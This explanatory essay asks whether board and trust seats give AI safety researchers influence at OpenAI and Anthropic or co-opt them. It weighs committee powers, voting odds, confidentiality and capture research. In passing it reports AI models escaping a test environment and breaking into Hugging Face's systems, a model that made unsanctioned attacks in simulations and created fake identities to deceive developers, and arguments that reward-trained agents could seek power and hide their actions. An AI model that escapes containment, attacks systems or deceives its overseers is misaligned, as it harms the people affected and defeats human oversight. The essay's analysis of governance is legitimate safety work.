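# Do company board seats give academic AI safety researchers influence, or co-opt them?

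## What seats have researchers held, and what would count as influence or co-optation?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have unusual governance structures. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors of that company, which makes Claude. Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

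AI safety is research on the dangers of advanced AI, which range from misuse by criminals to the loss of human control over the systems. Over the past decade, a few people who study these dangers, or have worked to reduce them, have sat on company boards, board committees or governing trusts. A safety seat is a place on one of these bodies that someone holds for their expertise in AI safety. Supporters think such a seat gives a researcher information that outsiders lack and a say over which models the company launches. Critics think the company benefits more, because it gains a reputable name and faces one fewer person free to complain. Much depends on the seat, because some carry far more power than others.

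### Five kinds of seat

A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the rest. Directors act by vote, and a single director cannot give orders to staff. On a board of seven, four votes carry a motion, so a researcher who wants to stop something needs three allies. Directors must also put the organisation's interests (for a nonprofit, its charitable purpose) ahead of their own and those of any other employer. This duty of loyalty brings a duty of confidentiality, so a director who hears something alarming in a board meeting ordinarily cannot publish it.

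A board may delegate work to a committee of its members. Some committees can make decisions for the board and others can only make recommendations, so judging a member's influence requires knowing the committee's powers and who else sits on it. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security across OpenAI, including model releases. When OpenAI (2024) announced that the computer scientist Zico Kolter was joining the committee, it described the committee's job as making recommendations. Sam Altman, the chief executive whose projects the committee reviewed, was also a member then. He left the next month, when OpenAI also gave the committee the power to delay a launch.

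A non-voting observer attends board meetings and normally receives the same papers as the directors, but can influence decisions only by persuasion. Observers do not ordinarily owe a director's duty of loyalty. They promise confidentiality by contract instead, and the board can ask them to leave the room. One person can hold both voting and observer seats. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, would join its own board and the SSC, and would be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC. He therefore has a vote on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, but not on the board of the company itself, which builds and sells the models.

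The trustees of Anthropic's LTBT have less direct influence over model launches. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, the trust holds special shares that have no economic value but let it elect a growing part of the seven-person board, eventually a majority. Trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions but have no vote on them. A trustee who objected to a new model would have to talk management out of releasing it, or persuade fellow trustees to elect directors who shared the objection, by which time the model would probably be on sale.

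Advisers have the least power. They have no vote and no right to attend board meetings, and the company may ignore their advice or stop asking for it. This is true whether or not they are paid, though a paid adviser has a fee to lose. Several of the people below have held advisory posts elsewhere. Christopher Stubbs, for instance, belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology.

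### The people who have held them

Five people matter most to the argument. Christiano has two rows in the table because he has held seats at both companies.

| Person | Home institution | Body | Dates | Vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Board of OpenAI's nonprofit | 2021 to November 2023 | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur; RAND Corporation | Board of OpenAI's nonprofit | 2018 to November 2023 | Yes |
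| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon University | Board of OpenAI's nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation); SSC, as chair since September 2024 | August 2024 to present | Yes at the nonprofit; observer at OpenAI Group PBC since the restructuring of October 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | Anthropic's LTBT | 2023 to April 2024 | Only on the choice of directors |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center (founder); US government | Board of the OpenAI Foundation; SSC | September 2026 to present | Yes at the Foundation; observer at OpenAI Group PBC |
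| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard University | Anthropic's LTBT | October 2026 to present | Only on the choice of directors |

Of these five people, only Kolter, a professor, clearly fits the phrase "academic AI safety researcher". Stubbs is also a professor, but he is an astrophysicist, not a safety researcher. Toner worked on strategy and research at a Georgetown policy centre but had no faculty post. McCauley came from the technology business and from RAND, a policy research institute. Christiano has worked at OpenAI, at his own nonprofit and for the US government.

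Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department. He works on robustness, which concerns whether a model still behaves properly when given inputs designed to make it fail. In 2023, before he joined OpenAI's board, his team published an automated way to bypass the safeguards of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, when he was appointed he was also chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, and he had earlier been chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai.

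Christiano is harder to classify as an outsider. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. There he contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its later behaviour. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government at the AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he is still a senior technical adviser. Because of his OpenAI seat, he will recuse himself at CAISI from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all evaluations of models, according to a note at the foot of the OpenAI Foundation's announcement. The government therefore keeps his advice on other subjects but loses an experienced evaluator of every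 company's models, not only OpenAI's.

Stubbs is best known for work showing that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024. He uses AI as a scientist, and Kahn reported that he has written about how to keep research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised his record of following evidence that went against the prevailing view in his field. These may be good reasons to make him a trustee, but they are not expertise in AI safety, and his place on the trust is not strictly a safety seat. He is in the table because he is a university scientist with a say in choosing the directors of a leading AI company, so the hopes and worries about researchers in such positions apply to him almost unchanged.

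### What Selznick meant by co-optation

The charge that a company has "co-opted" its critics borrows a term from the sociologist Philip Selznick. His book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and generated electricity in the American South. Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing new people or groups into an organisation's leadership or policy-making structure "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, *Philip Selznick*, 1964). *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) traces research on organisations as sites of political struggle among interest groups back to Selznick's book.

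That definition leaves open whether the newcomers get any power. Selznick thought they sometimes did, and distinguished two forms of co-optation. An organisation uses formal co-optation when it needs legitimacy or an orderly way of reaching the public. It gives outsiders titles, committee seats and a share of the work, and so a share of the responsibility for what it does, but keeps the power to decide. Informal co-optation happens under pressure from people who are already strong enough to harm the organisation. It then gives up some real control over policy, usually without saying so, because admitting it openly would damage its standing as an independent authority.

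The TVA did both. It brought local farmers' associations into the running of its fertiliser trials, which made the programme look like the work of the valley's own people without giving the associations real power. It also left much of its agricultural policy to the region's agricultural colleges and the farm lobby allied with them. Those groups defended the agency against its opponents and in return gained real power over its policy. Under their influence, the TVA backed away from its early policy of keeping a wide belt of land around its reservoirs in public hands.

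Selznick's later book, *The Organizational Weapon*, describes the reverse process, in which Communist parties placed members inside other organisations to steer them. As Betz summarises it, the parties constantly risked a member coming to put the host organisation's interests above the party's. Safety researchers are a very different group, and they join by invitation, but someone who takes a seat hoping to change a company runs the same risk of coming to put its interests first.

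Later writers often use "co-optation" more narrowly. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups and asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice, and whether it won any of the changes it wanted. He used "co-optation" only for groups that won acceptance but none of the changes they wanted. Most critics of safety seats have Gamson's meaning in mind. Selznick's wider meaning is more useful for judging a board seat because it includes cases where a company disarms a critic while also giving way to them.

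A powerful body may invite its critics in without trying to neutralise them. Holdo (2020), in *Power Games*, argues that even if political elites always act to keep their power, co-optation will often not be their rational choice. Holdo writes about social movements and governments, so the argument applies to companies only by analogy, but it supports placing the burden of proof on those who allege co-optation. A company that offers a researcher a seat sees some advantage in doing so, and that advantage might simply be better advice.

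### How to tell them apart

A researcher with a seat has influence if the company makes different decisions than it would have made without them. For example, executives might plan a launch for March, then move it to June after a committee member objects to the state of the safety tests. The delay alone would not prove influence, because the cause may have been a regulator's call or a model that did not work. Influence can also leave no trace, since executives who expect an objection may never make the proposal. The most convincing evidence would be a dated proposal from management, an objection on the record and a different decision afterwards. Board minutes might contain all three, but outsiders seldom see them.

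If co-optation happens as critics describe it, the company should gain credibility or face less public criticism without changing its decisions. Signs of added credibility include regulators, journalists or prospective employees citing the appointment as a reason to trust the company. Changes in criticism can be checked by comparing what the researcher said publicly before and after joining the board. The company's decisions matter to this test because if the researcher has made its launches safer, the company has earned some of the extra trust, and it would be odd to hold that trust against either of them.

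Motives are mostly unobservable, so the tests for influence and co-optation are both based on effects. They measure different effects, so a seat can meet both tests or neither.

| | Decisions differ from what management wanted | Decisions unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Company gains credibility or faces less criticism** | Both influence and co-optation. A director gets a launch delayed, stops criticising the company in public, and the company cites the director's presence to regulators. | Co-optation alone. The company cites the director's presence to regulators and launches on the day it had planned. |
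| **No gain in credibility, no drop in criticism** | Influence alone. A director gets a launch delayed, and the company's critics are as loud and as numerous as before. | Neither. A director attends, loses the votes, and nobody outside takes any notice. |

The TVA's farm lobby belongs in the top left box, and its farmers' associations belong in the top right. People arguing about AI companies tend to ignore either the left boxes or the right ones, depending on their sympathies, and hardly anyone mentions the case where a seat makes no difference.

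Testing whether directors still criticise a company publicly requires knowing what they said when they joined. Kolter's statement in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* provides little basis for comparison, because he looked forward to helping guide the "amazing work" at OpenAI and named no worry about the company's practices. Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, provides a much better one. Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and asked the rest of the world to judge all AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over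 the next year and 15% over the next three, as a rough statement of belief rather than the output of a model. If he stops discussing the risk or lowers his estimates, people will be able to see the change, but will find it harder to see the reason. He could have lowered his estimates because he had grown comfortable on the board, or because he had seen the company's safeguards improve but could not describe them under a director's duty of confidentiality.

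## What can a researcher do from a board seat that is hard to do from outside?

Christiano joined OpenAI's board because he thinks people could lose control of AI soon, and that OpenAI could make this much less likely if it chose to. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano's own forecast ranges from several months to several years. He argues that automated researchers would then find better algorithms, which would produce more and better automated researchers. He thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limited computing power. Six months of it could then bring more algorithmic progress than the industry has made in nearly a decade, and he believes the result would be superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything.

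Christiano also worries about how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for doing well and learns to maximize it. He thinks this could lead an AI agent to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done, and he wrote that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. If companies build superintelligence before they can align it more reliably, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and he thinks most people could die. His estimates of 4% over one year and 15% over three refer to this kind of loss of control.

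Christiano does not expect OpenAI to solve the problem alone, and wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. But a single developer can improve its safeguards, slow down where necessary, publish evidence about the risks and help to write shared standards, and a board can press for all of these. He also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously OpenAI's leaders and his fellow SSC members took the issues, which is praise for their attitudes rather than for the company's practices. Outsiders cannot verify what he argues for in committee. He has advised judging developers on verifiable behaviour, and by that standard outsiders should not treat his presence as evidence that OpenAI is safer.

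Two months later he sounded more worried. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked him about the risk of an AI takeover. Christiano put it roughly, as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and considerably higher if developers went ahead at full speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that a recent run of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had helped to change his view. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said the companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. He added that intruders with very little skill had recently got into both companies' systems.

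Other people have taken board seats for similar reasons. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk, promised OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money itself. Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's self-governance could be a model for others, but that their experience had convinced them self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit.

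Some safety researchers argue for working inside an AI company as an employee. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, imagined a company whose leaders cared little about the danger but which employed about ten people who did. He thought those ten could still put in place some safeguards that needed few resources. A director might be able to get them more computing power or another month before launch, though directors don't build safeguards themselves.

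### Seeing unpublished results

Outsiders normally see a company's safety test results on the day it launches a model, in whatever form the company chooses to publish them. A member of the SSC can see results while there is still time to change the launch. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) so that the state would not object to its restructuring. Under the memorandum, the committee's chair, Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are sent about AI safety and security. These guarantees cover only the chair, so they do not extend to Christiano.

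The company must also give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge. If they disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. A committee member who suspects that a model behaves better when it detects a test could press for access to the unreleased model and to the engineers who trained it. An outside researcher with the same suspicion has to experiment on whatever version the company sells.

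A board committee can slow a launch without a vote by asking questions. Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had made two formal requests for delay. He said it had also asked many times for more information before its final review, and that these requests had ended up delaying the model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quoted his testimony. An executive can argue with an objection, but it is awkward to refuse information to a committee that must approve the launch.

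Directors still depend on what the company knows and chooses to pass on. Toner has said that OpenAI's earlier board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. During that week, directors could not have learned this from board papers, because management did not know. The campaign could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier failures to contain the models.

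Members also need time to read what they receive. They serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, said he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Ten months later, there was no public sign that it had hired any.

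### What one vote is worth

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the SSC can require safeguards and even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow, so a member can argue for a delay without showing that anyone has broken a rule. But the committee acts as a group, and the board resolution that sets out its authority is not public. The voting rule may not be public either.

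The following calculation is therefore illustrative and assumes that five members decide by simple majority. O'Brien counted four members in November 2025, so Christiano's arrival would make five if nobody has left.

Suppose a researcher on the committee wants to delay a launch. The researcher's vote changes the result only if the other four members split two against two. If each of them favours delay with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of an even split is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², where 6 is the number of ways to pick the two who favour delay. If they are as likely to favour delay as to oppose it, *p* is 0.5 and the researcher's vote is decisive 37.5% of the time. If they nearly always side with management, *p* might be 0.1, and the figure falls to about 4.9%.

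The table adds two cases between these extremes. The last column gives the chance that a delay passes when the researcher votes for it.

| The other four members | Researcher's vote is decisive | Delay passes |
|---|---|---|
| Each favours delay with probability 0.1 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| One is certain to favour delay, the other three have probability 0.1 | 24.3% | 27.1% |
| Each favours delay with probability 0.3 | 26.5% | 34.8% |
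| Each favours delay with probability 0.5 | 37.5% | 68.8% |

When colleagues side with management, persuasion and information matter much more than the vote. A researcher who used a worrying test result to raise each colleague's probability of voting for a delay from 0.1 to 0.3 would increase the chance of a delay from about 5% to about 35%. Having one dependable ally would instead increase it to 27%. Christiano and Kolter may therefore matter partly because each makes the other's vote decide the outcome more often, though nobody outside knows how often they agree. The exact percentages should not be taken seriously, because they assume that members vote independently, and real members read the same papers and listen to the same executives.

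A researcher trying to persuade colleagues at OpenAI can also appeal to a legal duty. The memorandum requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. A director or observer can make that argument in the meeting where the decision happens, rather than only in an article. Christiano seems to think agreement inside the companies could achieve a great deal. According to Constantin, he said that if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a pause, it would be reasonably likely to happen, though he did not say where anyone stood.

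### A say in who runs the company

Most decisions that affect safety never reach a board committee. Executives decide how much computing power the safety teams get, whom to promote and how to respond when a test goes wrong. Choosing the executives could therefore matter more than voting on any one launch. The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, who can dismiss the company's chief executive. In 2023, before OpenAI restructured, the nonprofit's board directly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

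This power is hard for a researcher to use now because the two boards have nearly the same members. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Christiano is now a second exception. To replace the company's directors, the two of them would have to persuade a majority of the Foundation's board, and most of the people they needed would be voting on their own seats.

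### The threat to resign

A director who keeps losing votes can resign without anyone's agreement. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of the choice between leaving a declining organisation (exit) and staying to try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes unhappy people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work. Managers take complaints more seriously when they believe the person complaining might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who would have complained most effectively may leave first.

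Safety researchers on a board can make an unusually strong threat to resign. A company that gains credibility from a researcher's name can lose more than it gained if the researcher resigns over a launch, so the same credibility that critics object to gives the researcher leverage. A public resignation also warns outsiders without disclosing anything confidential, and the threat is believable from someone with a university post or a research organisation to go back to. But the researcher can carry it out only once, and then has no vote, no access to new test results and no say in who takes the seat next.

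Hirschman also explained why people who ought to resign often stay. A customer who stops buying a bad product no longer suffers from it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, so the official is really choosing whether to object from inside or outside. As things get worse, the official may feel a growing duty to stay and prevent further harm. Hirschman had in mind members of Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues grew used to their objections and discounted them.

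Christiano could face the same problem. If he comes to think the risk is 10% instead of 4%, he has stronger reasons both to resign in protest and to stay and help. He did not say in his statement what would make him leave. If he told the board in advance, even privately, a threat to resign would be more credible, and it would be harder for him to keep finding reasons to stay.

Securities law is unlikely to help him. When a director of a US-listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company must disclose the disagreement. OpenAI is still privately held, though Not For Private Gain cited reports that it plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Even after a listing, the rule would not cover Kolter or Christiano, because they are observers on the listed company's board, not directors.

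### How much outsiders can do

Independent evaluators can publish findings that a director would have to keep confidential. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its findings on GPT-6 Astra. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the institute found the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and had created fake identities to deceive software developers. Anyone could read the findings and judge OpenAI by them, as Christiano recommends. But OpenAI had already released the model, and the report could not reverse that.

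Jackson mainly argues, in the AI news outlet Transformer, that no private company should decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release. He was responding to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. He gave the company credit for this, but objected that companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models, and that a cautious company may lose customers to a reckless one. He wants governments to assess models and decide. This is a serious objection to relying on safety seats, because even a perfect SSC would govern only OpenAI. It does not show that researchers should refuse seats while governments lack that power, because until then someone at the company will make the decision.

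Existing regulation is weaker than what Jackson wants. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking that law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Penalties could run into millions of dollars, which is little for a company in which the nonprofit's stake alone is worth close to $200 billion. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law set a low standard, since companies mostly choose their own plans. A director might have been able to raise the same concern before the release, when the problem would have been easier to fix.

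Officials had more power when OpenAI needed their cooperation. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained in exchange for allowing the restructuring. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. But OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. This outside check gives researchers on the committee some security, because OpenAI cannot weaken the SSC without the state knowing.

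The press can act faster than regulators. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Within days the company apologised and said it would not enforce them. This is unusually clear evidence of influence because the policy, the objection and the reversal are all public. The two delays that Kolter described may have mattered more, but the public does not know when they happened or why. Journalists would find it harder to force a change over a subtle flaw in an unreleased model, because someone would first have to leak it, and it would be harder to explain and to fix than an unfair contract.

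Employees know more than journalists and are hard for the companies to replace. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman supported the call. The letter may have influenced them, but so may the break-ins by AI models that companies disclosed that summer.

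Two developments in late 2026 could give outsiders more of a director's advantages. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays would have some of a paid adviser's weaknesses. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further and proposes a law that would place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. These evaluators could see test results every day instead of at occasional meetings, and would not owe the company a director's duty of loyalty. If they could also report to a government able to stop a model, a safety seat would have few advantages besides a say in who runs the company.

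### Would someone worse take the seat?

Supporters of safety seats often argue that if a worried researcher declines, the company will appoint someone less worried. OpenAI did have to put someone in a position like Christiano's. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year of the restructuring the nonprofit's board had to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who were not on the company's board. Kolter was one. The second had to be in place by late October 2026 but was not required to know anything about AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September.

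Instead of choosing Christiano, OpenAI could have asked someone already on both boards to leave the company's, because California's memorandum called for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. It could also have chosen another business leader. Not For Private Gain noted that the two people who had recently joined both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, each run a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. They may be good directors, but neither is known for work on AI safety. Christiano probably knows much more about how models fail than a current director or another business leader would.

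Christiano adds less if OpenAI would otherwise have appointed another safety researcher. The Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", which suggests it might have. In that case, he contributes only what the other researcher would not have, and he gave up some of his government work to take the seat.

The argument that someone worse would take the seat also has a moral difficulty, which the philosopher Bernard Williams explored in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought a person's own commitments should count in such a decision, even when refusing would lead to a worse result. A seat on a safety committee is much easier to defend than George's job, because its purpose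 is to prevent harm. But the same argument can excuse joining almost any organisation, so a researcher needs another reason to think the seat will do good.

People who make the replacement argument also tend to take the terms of the seat for granted. A company that wants a particular researcher's name may offer more to get it, such as paid staff for the committee, a vote on the company's board or a written right to speak publicly about risk. A researcher who accepts at once, for fear of who might take the seat instead, gives up the best chance to ask for these terms. Christiano mentioned no such conditions in his statement, nor did the Foundation when it announced his appointment.

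## How could a seat lend a company legitimacy and quiet its critics?

Industry capture occurs when an industry's money, access or appointments bend research or regulation towards its interests. Most research on capture in AI is about funding and lobbying, so it is only indirectly relevant to board seats. But critics of safety seats rely on its arguments, several of which would apply in a boardroom.

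### The argument about capture

Meredith Whittaker argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the AI advances of the preceding decade came less from new scientific ideas than from data and computing power, which a few companies controlled. Whittaker had left Google in 2019 and is now president of the messaging service Signal. She argued that university researchers needed those companies' resources to do leading work, and so had reason not to offend them. She compared this with the US military's hold over American science during the Cold War. She also pointed to Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google until the company pushed her out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

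Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla tried to measure this dependence in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They searched public records, such as CVs, for money that large technology companies had given to computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the faculty whose funding they could establish, 52% had received money from these companies, as had 58% of those working on AI ethics. The Abdallas compared the companies to cigarette manufacturers, which paid for research partly to look responsible and to find scientists whose views were useful to them.

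Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that governments could leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require modest technical adjustments, or restrict and even ban some uses of AI. In Ochigame's account, companies supported academic work on ethics because it made voluntary principles and modest adjustments look sufficient, which helped them avoid bans.

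Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies sway policymakers. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering officials towards some problems and away from others), and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned the capture of academics, nine information management, and seven officials' deference to high-status people. These counts reflect what the experts worry about and don't measure how often each kind of influence occurs.

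None of these four works tests whether a board seat changes what a researcher thinks or says. The Abdallas counted who had taken money but did not measure its effect. Research on tobacco comes closer to measuring an effect. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews for *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They found that 94% of reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. Some of that gap may exist because the industry sought out scientists who already doubted the harm.

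Unlike a grant, a board seat also gives a researcher a vote on what the company does and access to its internal documents. In return, the researcher accepts duties of loyalty and confidentiality that few grants impose. Companies can give grants to hundreds of researchers but have only a few seats to offer, so the percentages from the funding studies don't carry over to boards. The ways a company might gain from the relationship carry over more easily, and each should leave different evidence.

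| How the seat might co-opt | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The company picks agreeable people | Records showing that it passed over equally qualified critics |
| A respected name reassures outsiders | Officials, customers or journalists citing the appointment itself, rather than any change in practice, as a reason for trust |
| Confidentiality keeps the holder quiet | Problems the holder knew about becoming public only through other people, or after the holder left |
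| Management controls what the holder sees | Important results that executives had and the board did not receive |
| Colleagues and pay shift the holder's judgement | The holder becoming more favourable to the company than similar experts who have the same information |
| Peers hesitate to criticise a friend | Researchers close to the holder treating that company more gently than its rivals |

### Picking agreeable people

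A company doesn't need to silence a director if it appoints a researcher who was already unlikely to criticize it. Comparing the researcher's public statements before and after the appointment would then show no change, and the researcher could truthfully deny any pressure.

Directors on any board normally agree with some of the organisation's aims. When OpenAI announced that Toner was joining, she said she strongly believed in its aim of building AI for everyone's benefit, and Altman praised her emphasis on safety. Two years later she voted to dismiss him, so a warm statement on joining is poor evidence that a director will be compliant.

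Christiano arrived with a much bleaker view of the industry, but OpenAI could still have preferred him to other worried researchers. Commenters discussed the choice on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, below Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). One recalled that the field's two main thinkers had long been Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought alignment extremely difficult, and Christiano, who thought people had a reasonable chance of aligning systems built with familiar methods. Others objected to calling Christiano an optimist, and one cited a 2016 essay in which he was "extremely unhappy" with the level of risk.

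Both descriptions could be right. OpenAI appointed someone who is very worried but believes that AI companies can reduce the danger. It would have been surprising if it had appointed someone who thinks no company should build these systems. Selecting members this way would give the board a narrower range of opinion than the field has, but would not make it complacent. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did this, because the names of any other candidates are not public.

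### A reassuring name

The day after Christiano's appointment, the French technology site Clubic presented it as reassuring news. Rahmoune (2026), in *OpenAI : un chercheur catastrophiste sur l'avenir de l'IA rejoint le conseil d'administration*, opened by claiming that OpenAI was starting to take AI safety seriously and offered Christiano's arrival as the proof, though he had not yet had time to change anything. Christiano had written that his joining was not an endorsement, but a director cannot control how other people use the news.

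Reports can also make a seat sound more powerful than it is. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that the researcher was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Readers would reasonably have believed that OpenAI had given a safety researcher a vote in running the business.

Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) was more critical, calling the appointment a very political signal and not a reassuring one. OpenAI was facing questions about its models' break-ins, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned that week in protest at what Coxon saw as irresponsible AI development. Selznick's definition of co-optation requires a threat, and OpenAI plainly faced one. But Delaware's October deadline meant OpenAI had to appoint someone to a position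 like Christiano's that autumn even if its models had behaved perfectly, so the timing reveals little about its motives.

The OpenAI Foundation clearly valued Christiano's independence. It described him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and in the same announcement mentioned the year of reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those officials had already relied on a safety seat, since their agreements with OpenAI give Kolter's committee an important role. In exchange, they got written powers and access for the committee, which is better than relying on a member's reputation. So far there is no public example of a regulator or large customer trusting OpenAI more because of Christiano.

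### What directors say in public

The best reply to the charge that a board seat silences critics is that Christiano has spoken out forcefully. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* that he told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He put the chance that misaligned AI would end normal life for them within a year at perhaps 20%, including harm short of a takeover. He thought the odds of a takeover would be about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

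On Patel's podcast a week later, Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down. He also called for the halt to algorithmic improvements described above. According to Constantin, fixing the companies' security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12, so Christiano was asking OpenAI and its rivals to give up a great deal of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, praised the interview and noted that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016. This is evidence that two months on the board had not changed his basic view of the dangers.

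Some critics would not count warnings of this kind as criticism. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group Whittaker co-founded, argued that talk of imminent human-level AI helps companies escape scrutiny. A warning that OpenAI's products may soon overpower governments implies that they are extraordinarily capable, and could draw attention away from more ordinary harms. But Christiano also asked the companies to stop doing something their competitive position depends on, which makes his warning hard to read as advertising.

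A more serious limitation is that Christiano mostly criticises the industry rather than specific decisions at OpenAI. He did say that intruders had reached internal systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Patel could point to public research describing one such intrusion. Christiano has not said publicly whether a given OpenAI model launched too early, something a committee member would know and the public would want to hear. Confidentiality may therefore affect what a director talks about much more than how often or how forcefully they speak.

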